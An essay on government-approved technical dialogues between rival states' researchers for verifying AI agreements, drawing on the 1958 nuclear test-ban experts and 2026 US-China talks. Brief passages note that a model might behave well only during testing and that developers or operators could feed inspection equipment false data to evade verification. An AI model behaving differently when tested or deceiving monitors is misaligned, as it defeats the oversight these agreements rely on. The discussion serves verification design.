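# Government-approved dialogue among researchers on how to verify AI agreements

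## What a government-approved technical dialogue is for

A government-approved technical dialogue is a set of meetings in which researchers from rival countries, with their governments' consent, work on a technical question that a future agreement would raise. The researchers cannot bind their states, but they can find out whether a method works, where it fails and what each side would have to give up to use it. Scientists from East and West held such meetings during the Cold War, first on detecting nuclear tests and later on chemical weapons.

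To verify an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), one state must be able to tell whether another is keeping to the agreed limits. The limits might cover the size of the models that companies train, the safety tests that a model must pass, or the number of specialized chips in a country. Most proposals start from the chips and the calculations that run on them, which specialists call compute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives three reasons: the most capable AI systems need enormous numbers of chips, large data centers are easier to spot than data or code, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

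### Showing compliance without giving away secrets

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines verification as any process by which the members of an agreement can assess each other's compliance. This includes satellite photographs and espionage, which do not require the observed state's cooperation, and inspections and monitoring devices, which do. When the two sides cooperate, the party trying to show that it complies is the prover, and the party examining the evidence is the verifier. Under a mutual agreement, each state plays both roles.

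Computer scientists have long used "verification" in a narrower sense. *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* (Trager 2025) distinguishes the two uses by who controls the system. An engineer verifying her own program can inspect it at will. A state that wants to verify a rival's data center has to examine a system the rival controls, and the rival may be trying to send a reassuring signal. The state therefore faces a problem of trust in addition to all the engineering difficulties.

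A satellite can locate a data center, but it cannot show whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or forecasting the weather. Even an inspector in the same room as a computer learns essentially nothing about its computations without special tools, according to researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where Harack and Trager work.

Tools that do show this may also expose secrets, a problem called the transparency-security tradeoff. Suppose a regulator wants to know that Coca-Cola contains no banned ingredient. The company could prove this by handing over its formula, but that would give away its best-known secret. It would much prefer to have a laboratory test only for the banned substance and report whether it is present. The Oxford researchers give the formula and state secrets as examples of information that no practical scheme can require a party to reveal.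 They note that aggregate road traffic data would pose no such problem.

Even a data center's location can be sensitive. If two states agree to cap their AI chips, the natural way to check is to send inspectors to every declared site to count them. But armed forces that depend on some of those chips will not want a rival to know where they all are, because the list would help anyone planning an attack. Harack and colleagues treat this as a central example of this tradeoff. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which advocates very strict limits and contains a full draft treaty, also lists leaks of sensitive information through verification among its plan's drawbacks.

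The tradeoff is more severe for some methods than others. It depends on how sensitive the information is, how much irrelevant material the inspector sees, and how much the rival's intelligence services already know. An inspection does the prover no harm if it reveals only what spies have already reported. A device that reported only compliance would do no harm either, and much of the research on AI verification is aimed at something close to that.

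A state can show that it has a data center by letting a verifier in, but it is harder to show that it has no others. Harack and colleagues therefore favor agreements that begin with declarations. The verifier then looks for discrepancies, and every chip the state can account for reduces the number that might be in forbidden use elsewhere.

### What approval adds to a private meeting

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track I talks are between officials. Track 1.5 talks bring together outside experts and officials, who often attend in a private capacity. Track II talks include only non-officials. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior academics such as Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, are at the unofficial end of this range. Harack and colleagues cite the dialogues' 2024 meeting in Venice for its emphasis on verification.

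A dialogue's track number does not show whether a government approved it. A Track II meeting may take place without any ministry's knowledge, or a ministry may have asked for it, chosen the question and arranged to read the answer. Talks among non-officials are called sanctioned dialogue when governments have knowingly permitted, encouraged or commissioned them. "Sanctioned" here means approved, not penalized.

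Government approval most immediately protects the people who attend. A researcher who explains to foreign colleagues how one might detect a hidden training run comes close to subjects that secrecy and export laws cover. Without permission, she bears the legal risk alone, and the careful researchers a dialogue most needs stay away. Written permission reduces that risk, at least for the subjects it names.

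Government approval can also give researchers information they would otherwise lack. Outsiders can design a verification method around published chip specifications, but they do not know what a defense ministry would refuse to show an inspector or which compromises it has already considered. They can spend years on a scheme that an official would have quickly rejected. A government can explain its objections at the start or send someone to the dialogue to do so.

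A group with a mandate, meaning a written statement of what it may and may not study and to whom it reports, also has a reader who asked the question and has some obligation to deal with the answer. A private group can only publish its findings and hope that someone in government reads them.

Government approval also has drawbacks. A scientist whose ministry will read the report may start to speak for the ministry, and foreign colleagues may mistake her guesses for official signals. Participants have more freedom when a government only permits the dialogue than when it commissions it, but they also have fewer resources.

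### Why the technical work might come first

The case for doing this work before any political agreement starts from the claim that a government will not negotiate limits it thinks nobody can check. Harack and colleagues explain this with the prisoner's dilemma, a model in which each of two players gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both cheat than if neither does. When the players meet repeatedly, complying can be the better choice, provided each can notice cheating and respond.

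They make the point in words, but a short calculation shows how much depends on noticing. Let a state earn R in each period while both sides comply, T in each period in which it cheats unnoticed, and P in each period after the deal has collapsed, with T greater than R and R greater than P. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that the state gives to the next period relative to the present one. If the other side takes k periods to discover the cheating and then abandons the deal for good, compliance is at least as profitable as cheating only when

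dᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. If discovery takes one period, d has to be at least 0.5. If it takes four periods, d has to be at least about 0.84, and for ten periods about 0.93. If the cheating is never discovered, the left-hand side falls to zero and no amount of patience is enough. A government that expects cheating to go undiscovered has little reason to open talks until someone shows it a detection method that works.

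The historical evidence for the claim is suggestive. Harack and colleagues say that states accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention only after negotiators had spent decades solving the problem of verification. They also say that new ways of verifying missiles widened the options for arms control late in the Cold War, and so helped make possible the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. But East-West relations were also improving in those years, so the order of events does not show that the technical work was decisive.

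States sometimes accept arms control agreements without verification. The great powers accepted the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification protocol, partly because they thought secret violations were unlikely to seriously threaten their security. Verification seems indispensable only when a hidden violation would do serious damage. Harack and colleagues expect states to see violations of AI agreements that way, given AI's possible military and economic value. That seems right for limits on the most powerful systems, but less obviously right for an agreement to share safety research, for example.

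The other half of the case for dialogue is about time. Harack and colleagues estimate to what extent states could verify different kinds of agreement now and after five years of serious effort.

| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share specialized AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
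| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computation | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centers | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

These are expert judgments that nobody has tested at scale. If they are roughly correct, early work matters most for agreements that would restrain AI development. The prospects for verifying weapons agreements are worse. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the American and Chinese presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). No written statement from the talks included this promise, and promises of this kind are among the hardest on the list to check.

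Lead times vary with the hardware. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build and deploy monitoring devices outside the AI chip after as little as several months of focused effort, whereas new mechanisms inside the chip would take several years to spread through the world's stock of chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found no consensus that hardware-based verification useful between states is feasible. Expert estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". This range should lower confidence in the table's optimistic entries. It is also a good reason to hold a dialogue, since an expert who thinks the task is impossible presumably has in mind some way of defeating the equipment, and those who disagree need to hear it.

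Technical progress alone will not produce an agreement. Harack and colleagues write that AI computations will remain largely unverifiable without the political will to install verification equipment. Politics also determines which methods a state can accept, so researchers who work without guidance from governments may solve the wrong problem. This risk strengthens the case for government-approved talks over purely private technical work.

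In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin put another task ahead of verification because they expect binding and verifiable agreements to take the United States and China a long time. They also say that neither country's leading AI companies now supply the information that even a channel for reporting incidents would need. No US federal law specifically requires these companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. This lack of information also makes verification harder, because a state that does not know what its own companies are doing would struggle to prove its compliance. But research on verification methods does not have to wait for reporting laws, and it could help legislators decide what companies should record.

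### Who proposes such a dialogue

Harack and colleagues make the most direct proposal. They want states to take several steps together, including allowing academics and civil society groups from all countries to discuss the technical side of verification, with the aim of reaching a common understanding of the problems and possible solutions. They add that such conversations would be more robust if states "explicitly carve out political space for them". They spend two sentences on the recommendation and ask governments only to permit the discussions, not to commission the work, choose the participants or promise to read the findings.

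The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief of June 2025 describes tasks that would in practice require a dialogue among researchers, though it does not recommend one. Several states would have to audit verification hardware and software together to check for backdoors, and rivals might jointly build and guard neutral data centers for sensitive checks. The Global Young Academy described a roundtable on verification where many attendees wanted the UN to act as a neutral platform for dialogue and to coordinate verification efforts.

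The Oxford and UN documents are not independent. Harack, Trager, Miles Brundage and Aaron Scher co-wrote the Oxford report and took part in the expert roundtable that informed the UN brief. Few specialists have thought hard about this subject so far, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than the number of publications might suggest.

A much larger group proposed something close to this in July 2026. In an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included senior executives. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reprinted the text with endorsements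 from OpenAI and Anthropic, and attributed a little under half of the signatures to Anthropic employees.

The letter does not mention verification or talks among researchers, though Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed it, called in a separate comment for the capacity for "credible, verifiable international coordination". The letter's premise is that competitive pressure stops any company or country from slowing down alone. One can fairly infer a need for verification from this, since each would want to see the others slow down too. The letter does show that many people at the companies whose data centers inspectors would have to examine want governments to prepare.

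In October 2026, about 400 other scientists called for a related institution, an international body to oversee containment standards and incident reporting for AI systems with advanced hacking abilities, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. A paper closer to the subject, Shih, Song and colleagues' *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, draws on past cooperation to examine what the two countries could and could not do together on verification. The Safe AI Forum published it on November 24, 2026.

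No government appears to have announced an expert group on verifying AI agreements. Washington and Beijing established a dialogue in September 2026 to exchange views on risks and benefits, according to the official wording quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The nearest expert body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations describes as 40 scientists and experts who serve in a personal capacity and whose findings go to governments. The panel is advisory and covers AI in general. News coverage is a weak guide to what governments have commissioned, though, because a ministry that had asked a few scientists to study verification would have good reasons to keep it secret.

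## What a government can authorize

A government can approve talks among researchers in several ways, and a ministry may use more than one at a time. A formal expert group requires the most commitment. The options differ in what they allow researchers to do, how much political difficulty they create for the government and how easily it can back out.

### Six forms of approval

The least a government can do is not object. Officials hear that researchers plan to meet foreign colleagues, grant the visas and say nothing. The researchers can discuss anything already public, but they learn no secrets and have no legal protection, since an official's silence is not a license. The government risks little, because it can say that the meeting was private and can stop the next one by refusing a visa. Private groups can still gain some standing over time. Kraft and Sachse describe how Pugwash, a series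 of conferences among scientists, built its identity on technical expertise relevant to disarmament negotiations. Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, its first secretary general.

A government goes a little further when an official briefs the participants before they leave and debriefs them afterwards. The official can tell them which subjects to avoid and what the ministry would like to find out. From the debriefing, the ministry learns what the other side's researchers think is feasible. The political risk is that foreign hosts who learn of a briefing may take their visitors for messengers, or for spies if an intelligence agency did the debriefing. The ministry has promised nothing, so it can withdraw simply by ending contact.

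An official who attends in a personal capacity can object to bad ideas and hear the rival's objections directly. She can speak without binding her ministry, but few people on the other side will believe that she speaks only for herself. Critics at home may portray her attendance as the start of a negotiation. Her ministry can decide not to send her next time, but the other side will notice her absence and wonder what it means.

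A government that commissions or funds a study pays for staff, test equipment and months of work, and may give the researchers access to unpublished data. Legislators can attack the spending, and the government may not like the findings. If the study finds that inspectors could verify some limit, the government loses a respectable reason for refusing to discuss it. The government can cancel the contract or keep the results to itself. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that American officials restricted their own experts in this way in June 2026, when they told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main source of expertise in testing advanced models, to pause publication of its evaluations.

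Leaders can also publicly direct their experts to meet. Officials who would not have risked contact with a rival can then say they were told to make it, and agencies that had ignored the subject must find someone to send. The leaders risk some of their own prestige, and opponents will ask what they gave away. Renouncing the statement would be embarrassing, but they rarely need to. If it named no experts, question or date, the agencies can let the matter lapse. The Asia Society analysis argues that a leader's endorsement produces "a channel, not a process" when no agency can follow it up.

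The form that commits governments most is an intergovernmental expert group. Governments appoint the delegates, the group has written terms of reference, and its report goes to every member state. Delegates can exchange official data and, if their governments instruct them to, make concessions that no private researcher could offer. This form is also the hardest to defend domestically, because a government that helps to design inspections has admitted that it might accept them. A government cannot leave the group without the other members noticing, but it can weaken the group less visibly by instructing its delegates to agree to nothing.

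### The 1958 Conference of Experts

The United States and the Soviet Union chose the most committed form in 1958. For more than a decade, the Americans had wanted a working control system before any political agreement on nuclear weapons, while the Soviets had wanted to ban the bomb first. In 1957 both sides suggested a ban on nuclear tests as a smaller first step, and the Americans proposed that scientists from East and West work out how to police it. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, called this a delaying tactic and said that technical experts could not solve political problems. President Eisenhower replied in April 1958 that an agreement could take effect much faster if experts had already worked out the practical details. Khrushchev accepted a month later, as Barth recounts in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*.

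Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told reporters that the American experts had "complete authority" to treat detection as a purely scientific question, and that he did not expect them to need political guidance. But politics influenced the choice of delegates. The United States sent Ernest Lawrence, who opposed a test ban; Robert Bacher, who moderately favored one; and James Fisk, a neutral chairman.

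The two sides also disagreed about the purpose of the conference. Soviet delegates spent the first two days trying to get the West to promise that testing would stop if the experts succeeded. According to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account for American intelligence readers, they then asked for a day's delay, evidently to get instructions, and dropped the demand.

From July 1 to August 21 the experts studied the sound waves in air and water, radioactive debris, radio waves and seismic waves that a nuclear explosion produces. Underground tests were the hardest to detect and identify. An explosion pushes the ground outward on all sides, whereas an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so seismologists looked at the first movement that each station recorded. The experts agreed that analysts would need a clear record of this movement from at least five stations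 to correctly identify 90 percent of earthquakes.

The number of control posts followed from that requirement. The Western delegation calculated that detecting explosions as small as one kiloton would take about 650 posts worldwide. The Soviet delegation proposed 100. The West then suggested designing the network for five kilotons, a third of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, which brought the estimates much closer, to 160 to 170 posts by Western criteria and 130 by Soviet ones. Just before the conference ended, the Soviet side accepted the Western figure, plus about ten ships. Between 15 and 20 of the posts would be on Soviet soil, each with a staff of 30 or more.

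Even this network would leave 20 to 100 events a year that might be explosions of five kilotons or more. The Soviet delegates therefore accepted the principle that inspectors could visit suspicious sites. After apparently waiting weeks for instructions, they also agreed that Soviet aircraft collecting debris over Soviet territory would carry foreign observers. Private scientists could not have made these concessions.

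Many of the Americans had arrived suspecting that Moscow wanted a weak system so that it could test in secret. But the Soviet delegates pressed for a network that could detect one-kiloton explosions, which a government planning to cheat would have been unlikely to want. Scoville reports that every Western representative he discussed this with changed his mind.

On August 21 the experts reported that a "workable and effective control system" was technically feasible. The next day Eisenhower announced that the United States would suspend its tests from October 31 and invited the Soviet Union to treaty talks, according to Time.

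The seismic estimates, however, rested on a single underground explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier. In October 1958 the United States set off seven more underground explosions, and five produced significant seismic waves. American seismologists concluded that small tests were considerably harder to detect and identify than the experts had thought. American diplomats presented the analysis in January 1959, but the Soviet side refused for months to consider it. In November it sent its seismologists to a second technical meeting, Technical Working Group 2.

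There the two delegations drew different curves through data from the same explosions. The Soviet scientists left out the smaller explosions and recalculated some magnitudes. In the formulas below, M is seismic magnitude, Y is the explosion's yield in kilotons, and the logarithm is base 10.

| | American scientists | Soviet scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | M = 3.65 + log Y | M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y |
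| Magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion | 3.65 | 4.2 |
| Magnitude of a five-kiloton explosion | 4.35 | 4.67 |
| Earthquakes a year stronger than a one-kiloton explosion | 25,000 | 3,000 |

The 1958 experts had put the last figure at 10,000. A difference of about half a magnitude thus determined whether monitors would have to distinguish a small bomb from 3,000 earthquakes or from 25,000.

The Americans also brought a theory of how to hide a test. In 1958, at Edward Teller's suggestion, physicists at the RAND Corporation had calculated that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity could make its seismic signal up to 300 times weaker than if the same bomb exploded underground without the cavity. This is called decoupling, because the cavity separates the explosion from the surrounding rock. In the American formula, the signal is proportional to the yield, so a 300-kiloton explosion, 20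 times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, could look like a one-kiloton explosion.

Two Americans defended the theory at the 1959 talks. Albert Latter opposed a test ban, but Hans Bethe was an outspoken supporter of arms control, which suggests that the theory was more than a pretext. One Soviet seismologist replied that a cavity would have essentially no effect, and a colleague suggested that it might even make the signal stronger.

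The talks ended in dispute. Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, although the Americans disagreed among themselves about the test ban. Yet he found no evidence in the official records that the Soviet scientists doubted their own arguments, and the American terms of reference did not tell delegates to stress disagreement. The data were uncertain enough that sincere people could read them in the way that suited their governments. In 1963 the nuclear powers banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground.

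Much of the trouble began with the mandates. In 1958 nobody had settled whether the experts' report was a provisional estimate or an agreed text. When the Americans brought new data, they had instructions to update the estimates, but the Soviet agenda ruled that out. Yevgeny Fedorov, who led the Soviet delegation, treated the 1958 report as binding and compared attempts to reinterpret it with readings of the Bible. He also rejected the American measurements because they came from a seismograph that did not match the 1958 specification, though the Americans answered that no existing instrument did.

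The governments also had not told the experts what size of nuclear test was too small to matter. The delegations raised the threshold from one kiloton to five because the number of monitoring posts had become unmanageable. In effect, they were deciding how much cheating a treaty could tolerate, which was a political question.

Although the two governments would still have wanted different answers, a better mandate could have established in advance that new data would reopen the findings. It could also have required the experts to look for ways of hiding a test and to report the cost of several thresholds, so that the governments could choose among them. An AI group would need such terms even more, because chips and training methods change quickly.

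### The official US-China dialogue

American and Chinese officials held their first formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese team. The talks produced no joint statement or common project, as Geopolitechs noted in *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. China also protested American restrictions on its AI sector, according to a Chinese radio report in 24 Chasa's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*.

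Later analysts blamed the choice of delegates but disagreed about who had sent the wrong people. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes American technical experts facing Chinese political and foreign policy officials, so that the talks drifted toward politics and trade. According to the Asia Society analysis, both sides lacked technical expertise, and this was the main reason the channel did not survive the change of administration in Washington. Chhabra and Center held security and diplomatic posts, which fits the Asia Society account better, though specialists may have accompanied them.

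Later in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Little else followed until President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Before the visit, China suggested a dialogue led by Treasury Secretary Bessent and a Chinese vice finance minister, Liao Min. Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves* pointed out that neither man's ministry specializes in AI.

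After the summit, Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. On May 19 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the presidents had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Washington did not immediately issue a matching statement.

Four months later, on September 24, China's commerce ministry said the two governments had held their first dialogue on AI, the same week that Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. That same morning Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

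Trump and Xi nevertheless agreed at their Washington summit to continue their dialogue. The White House announced that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would hold its next meeting by November and the two countries would set up a channel for incidents. It did not make clear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's foreign ministry announced the same dialogue and channel as part of an eight-point consensus, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

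Bessent was more specific on November 10, saying in prepared remarks that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after Washington tightened its chip restrictions. Xi called for closer coordination to address AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to the official Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

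The incident channel had made little visible progress. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the governments had agreed in principle to explore a notification mechanism, but that its scope and operation remained unclear. The newspaper reported no session of the AI dialogue, so the meeting due by November may have taken place quietly or not at all.

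Back in Washington on November 20, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details or timetable. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor the unwritten promise on military decisions, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two presidents and Vladimir Putin did put a promise of dialogue on nuclear risks in writing in Shenzhen, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

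Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They still have tariff cuts and a trade truce to settle there, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), so they may spend little time on AI.

In the official wording these outlets quote, neither president directs experts to meet. Only Bessent mentions testing, in his speech, as a subject he expected to discuss, and no one mentions verification. The leaders have approved talks but have not given any group of experts a question to answer.

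### Best practices or a verification group

MacCarthy and Schonander want a modest dialogue in which technical experts from government agencies meet regularly to compare how they test AI models and reduce the risks they find. The first topics would be cyberattacks, help with making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. The two sides would not trade concessions. Export controls, limits on open-source models and Chinese access to the best American models would stay off the agenda, because any of them could turn an exchange of methods into a dispute over who gets ahead.

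They offer the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as a model. Each president thought it wise to keep humans in control whatever the other did, and the two chose to say so together. Such an arrangement needs no inspectors, because neither side's restraint depends on the other's.

Relations between the two countries give some support to this modesty. VOA reported before the Shenzhen meeting that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could support. The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026) adds that the two governments are negotiating about different problems, with Washington talking about catastrophic misuse and Beijing concerned mainly about its technological lag. Chinese officials might therefore suspect that a group on verifying limits was meant to make that lag permanent.

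But best practices cover only what each country is willing to do alone. They do not help with limits that each would accept only if the other did too, and Trump's "joint guardrails" may include some of those. At the UN Security Council in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a sequence for such commitments. Governments would start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build systems to verify each other's commitments. A global alert system would come after that, according to Roytburg.

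The disagreement is largely about whether a joint study of verification is already a negotiation. MacCarthy and Schonander object to bargaining, but a study need not involve any. Researchers can learn how someone might fool an inspector without either government giving up a chip or a model. MacCarthy and Schonander also say that any work on international regulation should proceed separately from the risk dialogue, which would allow for a second group. Officials may still see the study as the first step toward limits they oppose. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission resisted moves toward a test ban in 1958, when Eisenhower was asking only for technical talks.

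Staffing would be difficult for either kind of group. The Asia Society analysis describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which the people who understand advanced models rarely have the power to decide anything about them. CAISI tests models through voluntary arrangements and cannot stop a release. In April 2026, the White House removed CAISI's new director after four days. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, has assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since 2024, but its expertise covers only part of the field. China has several interested ministries and a network of technical institutes, but no body with clear authority to evaluate advanced models.

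According to the analysis, a layered arrangement will probably emerge over at least one to two years, with political oversight above technical channels between expert bodies. A verification group could be one of those channels. If it failed or caused a scandal, the exchange of best practices could continue. But busy officials can more easily ignore a separate group, so both governments should promise in writing to answer its report.

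### A specimen mandate

If each government explains how it tests models before release, as in the exchange that Bessent described, the other will want to know whether the model on sale is the one that passed. Researchers can study how to verify this even if no one has agreed that tests should be compulsory.

The text below is an illustration, and no government has issued it. Its terms on evasion, thresholds and new data address the problems that arose in 1958 and 1959.

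| Part of the mandate | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | How could experts from one state confirm that an AI model released in the other is the same model that passed a stated safety test, without obtaining a copy of the model or any secret test material? How could a determined developer deceive them? |
| Exclusions | The group will not discuss whether states should require safety tests, and it will not discuss export controls or military systems. Members will not exchange classified information. |
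| Deliverable | The group will write one joint report on the available methods. For each method it will state what the method proves, what it exposes, what it costs, and how many trials support the estimate. It will report how often the method catches cheats who spend a little, a moderate amount or a great deal on evasion. The governments will decide what level of detection is adequate. Members who disagree will explain which data or assumptions divide them. |
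| Deadline | The group will deliver an interim report after six months and a final report after twelve. Both governments will reply in writing within 90 days of the final report. The mandate will then expire unless both renew it. |
| Status of findings | The findings are technical advice. They bind neither government and do not represent either government's negotiating position. Until the mandate expires, either government may submit new data or a new method of evasion, and the group will meet within 60 days to decide whether to revise its findings. |

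## Choosing conveners, participants and a venue

No single profession can answer the specimen mandate's question about matching a released model to a tested one, so the conveners should decide which skills they need before inviting anyone.

### The skills the question needs

A machine-learning researcher can tell the group how a developer might alter a model after the test, and whether a model might behave well only during testing. A cryptographer can design a way to compare the tested model with the released one without copying either. For example, the developer might publish a cryptographic commitment, a short code that commits the developer to the tested model without revealing it. But the code proves little unless the data center is running that model. The group therefore also needs chip and network engineers, who can explain what an inspector's equipment could observe there and how the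 operator might feed it false data.

Conveners might overlook experts in inspection practice and law. A former weapons inspector knows how hosts stall a visit and how much a tired team can check in a day. A lawyer can tell the group whether a government has the power to let foreigners into a private data center.

Researchers in the relevant technical fields already meet. On May 17, 2026, two American nonprofits, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers at a workshop held alongside a computer security conference, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). The organizers wanted work from machine learning, cryptography, computer systems and hardware security (*Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)*). Conveners could recruit technical participants there but would have to look elsewhere for inspectors and lawyers.

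Recruiting in China may be harder. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, the newsletter writer nacicankaya reported on a verification workshop in Berkeley started by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit. Participants thought that mainland China had a young but growing AI safety community and essentially no community working on AI treaties. This outside view may have missed work that Chinese institutes do not publish. If it is right, a Chinese convener would have to recruit cryptographers and engineers who are new to arms control and give them time to learn.

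Each country needs its own expert in every field, because a government will not take a rival's word that a piece of cryptography is sound. The five fields are machine learning, cryptography, chip and network engineering, inspection, and law, so the group needs ten experts. A co-chair from each country brings the total to twelve members.

### Distance from government

In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman of MIT defends keeping some distance from officials. Edelman is a former official who has taken part in unofficial US-China talks on AI for seven years. He argues that unofficial groups can explore ideas safely because governments have "total deniability" about the results. These groups also have time to hold hundred-hour dialogues or write a fifty-page study of every detail, which officials cannot do.

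Many dialogues compromise by inviting former officials. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, joined American and Chinese experts in Thailand in May 2024. His team met Pentagon officials beforehand and planned to meet them again afterwards, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. A former official like Shanahan knows his old department's concerns and can call former colleagues, while the department can truthfully say that he does not represent it.

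Former officials also tend to be more pessimistic, which may be useful, because a group made up only of enthusiasts could easily design a system that no negotiator would consider. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, asked seven former American officials and six participants in unofficial AI dialogues to rate twelve possible topics for official US-China talks. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress, nuclear risk and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The dialogue participants were more hopeful about nearly every topic. Kimmel found the respondents through personal contacts and referrals, so the poll shows little more than a difference in outlook.

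Company engineers know the data centers best, but their employers would be inspected and might prefer a lenient method. The conveners could ask the engineers to supply facts and look for flaws in proposals, but have members without a financial interest draw the conclusions.

### Size, continuity, place and money

If a two-day meeting has twelve hours of discussion, twelve people can each speak for an hour, forty for 18 minutes, and 4,200 for about ten seconds. Those times fall by about half if interpreters repeat each speech after the speaker finishes.

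Members should stay for the whole mandate, and their deputies should attend from the start. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China center and took part in the same talks as Edelman, describes progress there as "very jagged", because meetings that seem to achieve nothing are followed by sudden advances. New members would have to go through the slow part again. Shanahan recalled that the two sides in his group misunderstood each other about autonomous weapons until both wrote down their definitions. An American might say "system" where the Chinese term was translated as "platform". Each delegation should therefore bring an interpreter who has read the technical papers, and the group should agree on a bilingual glossary early.

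A third country suits technical sessions because neither side has to work on the other's territory. But scientists who meet in a capital can also see officials. At the 2024 Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), the scientists spent the second day presenting their proposals to senior Chinese officials and company heads, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. A verification group could do its technical work in a third country and present its interim and final reports in the two capitals.

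If one government pays for everything, the other will suspect it of influencing the conclusions. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls for many governments and philanthropists to fund verification research so that it stays independent. For a group of twelve, it would probably be enough for each government to pay for its own delegation and half of the shared costs, and for members to disclose any money they receive from AI companies.

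### Pugwash and the academies

Scientists built two quite different kinds of channel during the Cold War. One, Pugwash, grew out of a public appeal in 1955, in which Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other scientists warned that nuclear war might end the human race and urged scientists to meet. Two years later, 22 people from ten countries, nearly all of them scientists, met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting. The participants came from both sides of the Cold War, and one came from China.

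Participants in the first Pugwash conference attended as individuals, though the three Soviet guests included Alexander Topchiev, the chief scientific secretary of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. A standing committee organized further conferences, which soon had many more than the original 22 participants. Newcomers could bring new ideas, such as the sealed seismic stations that Pugwash scientists later proposed for monitoring a test ban. But changing attendance makes a conference poorly suited to working on one technical problem for a year.

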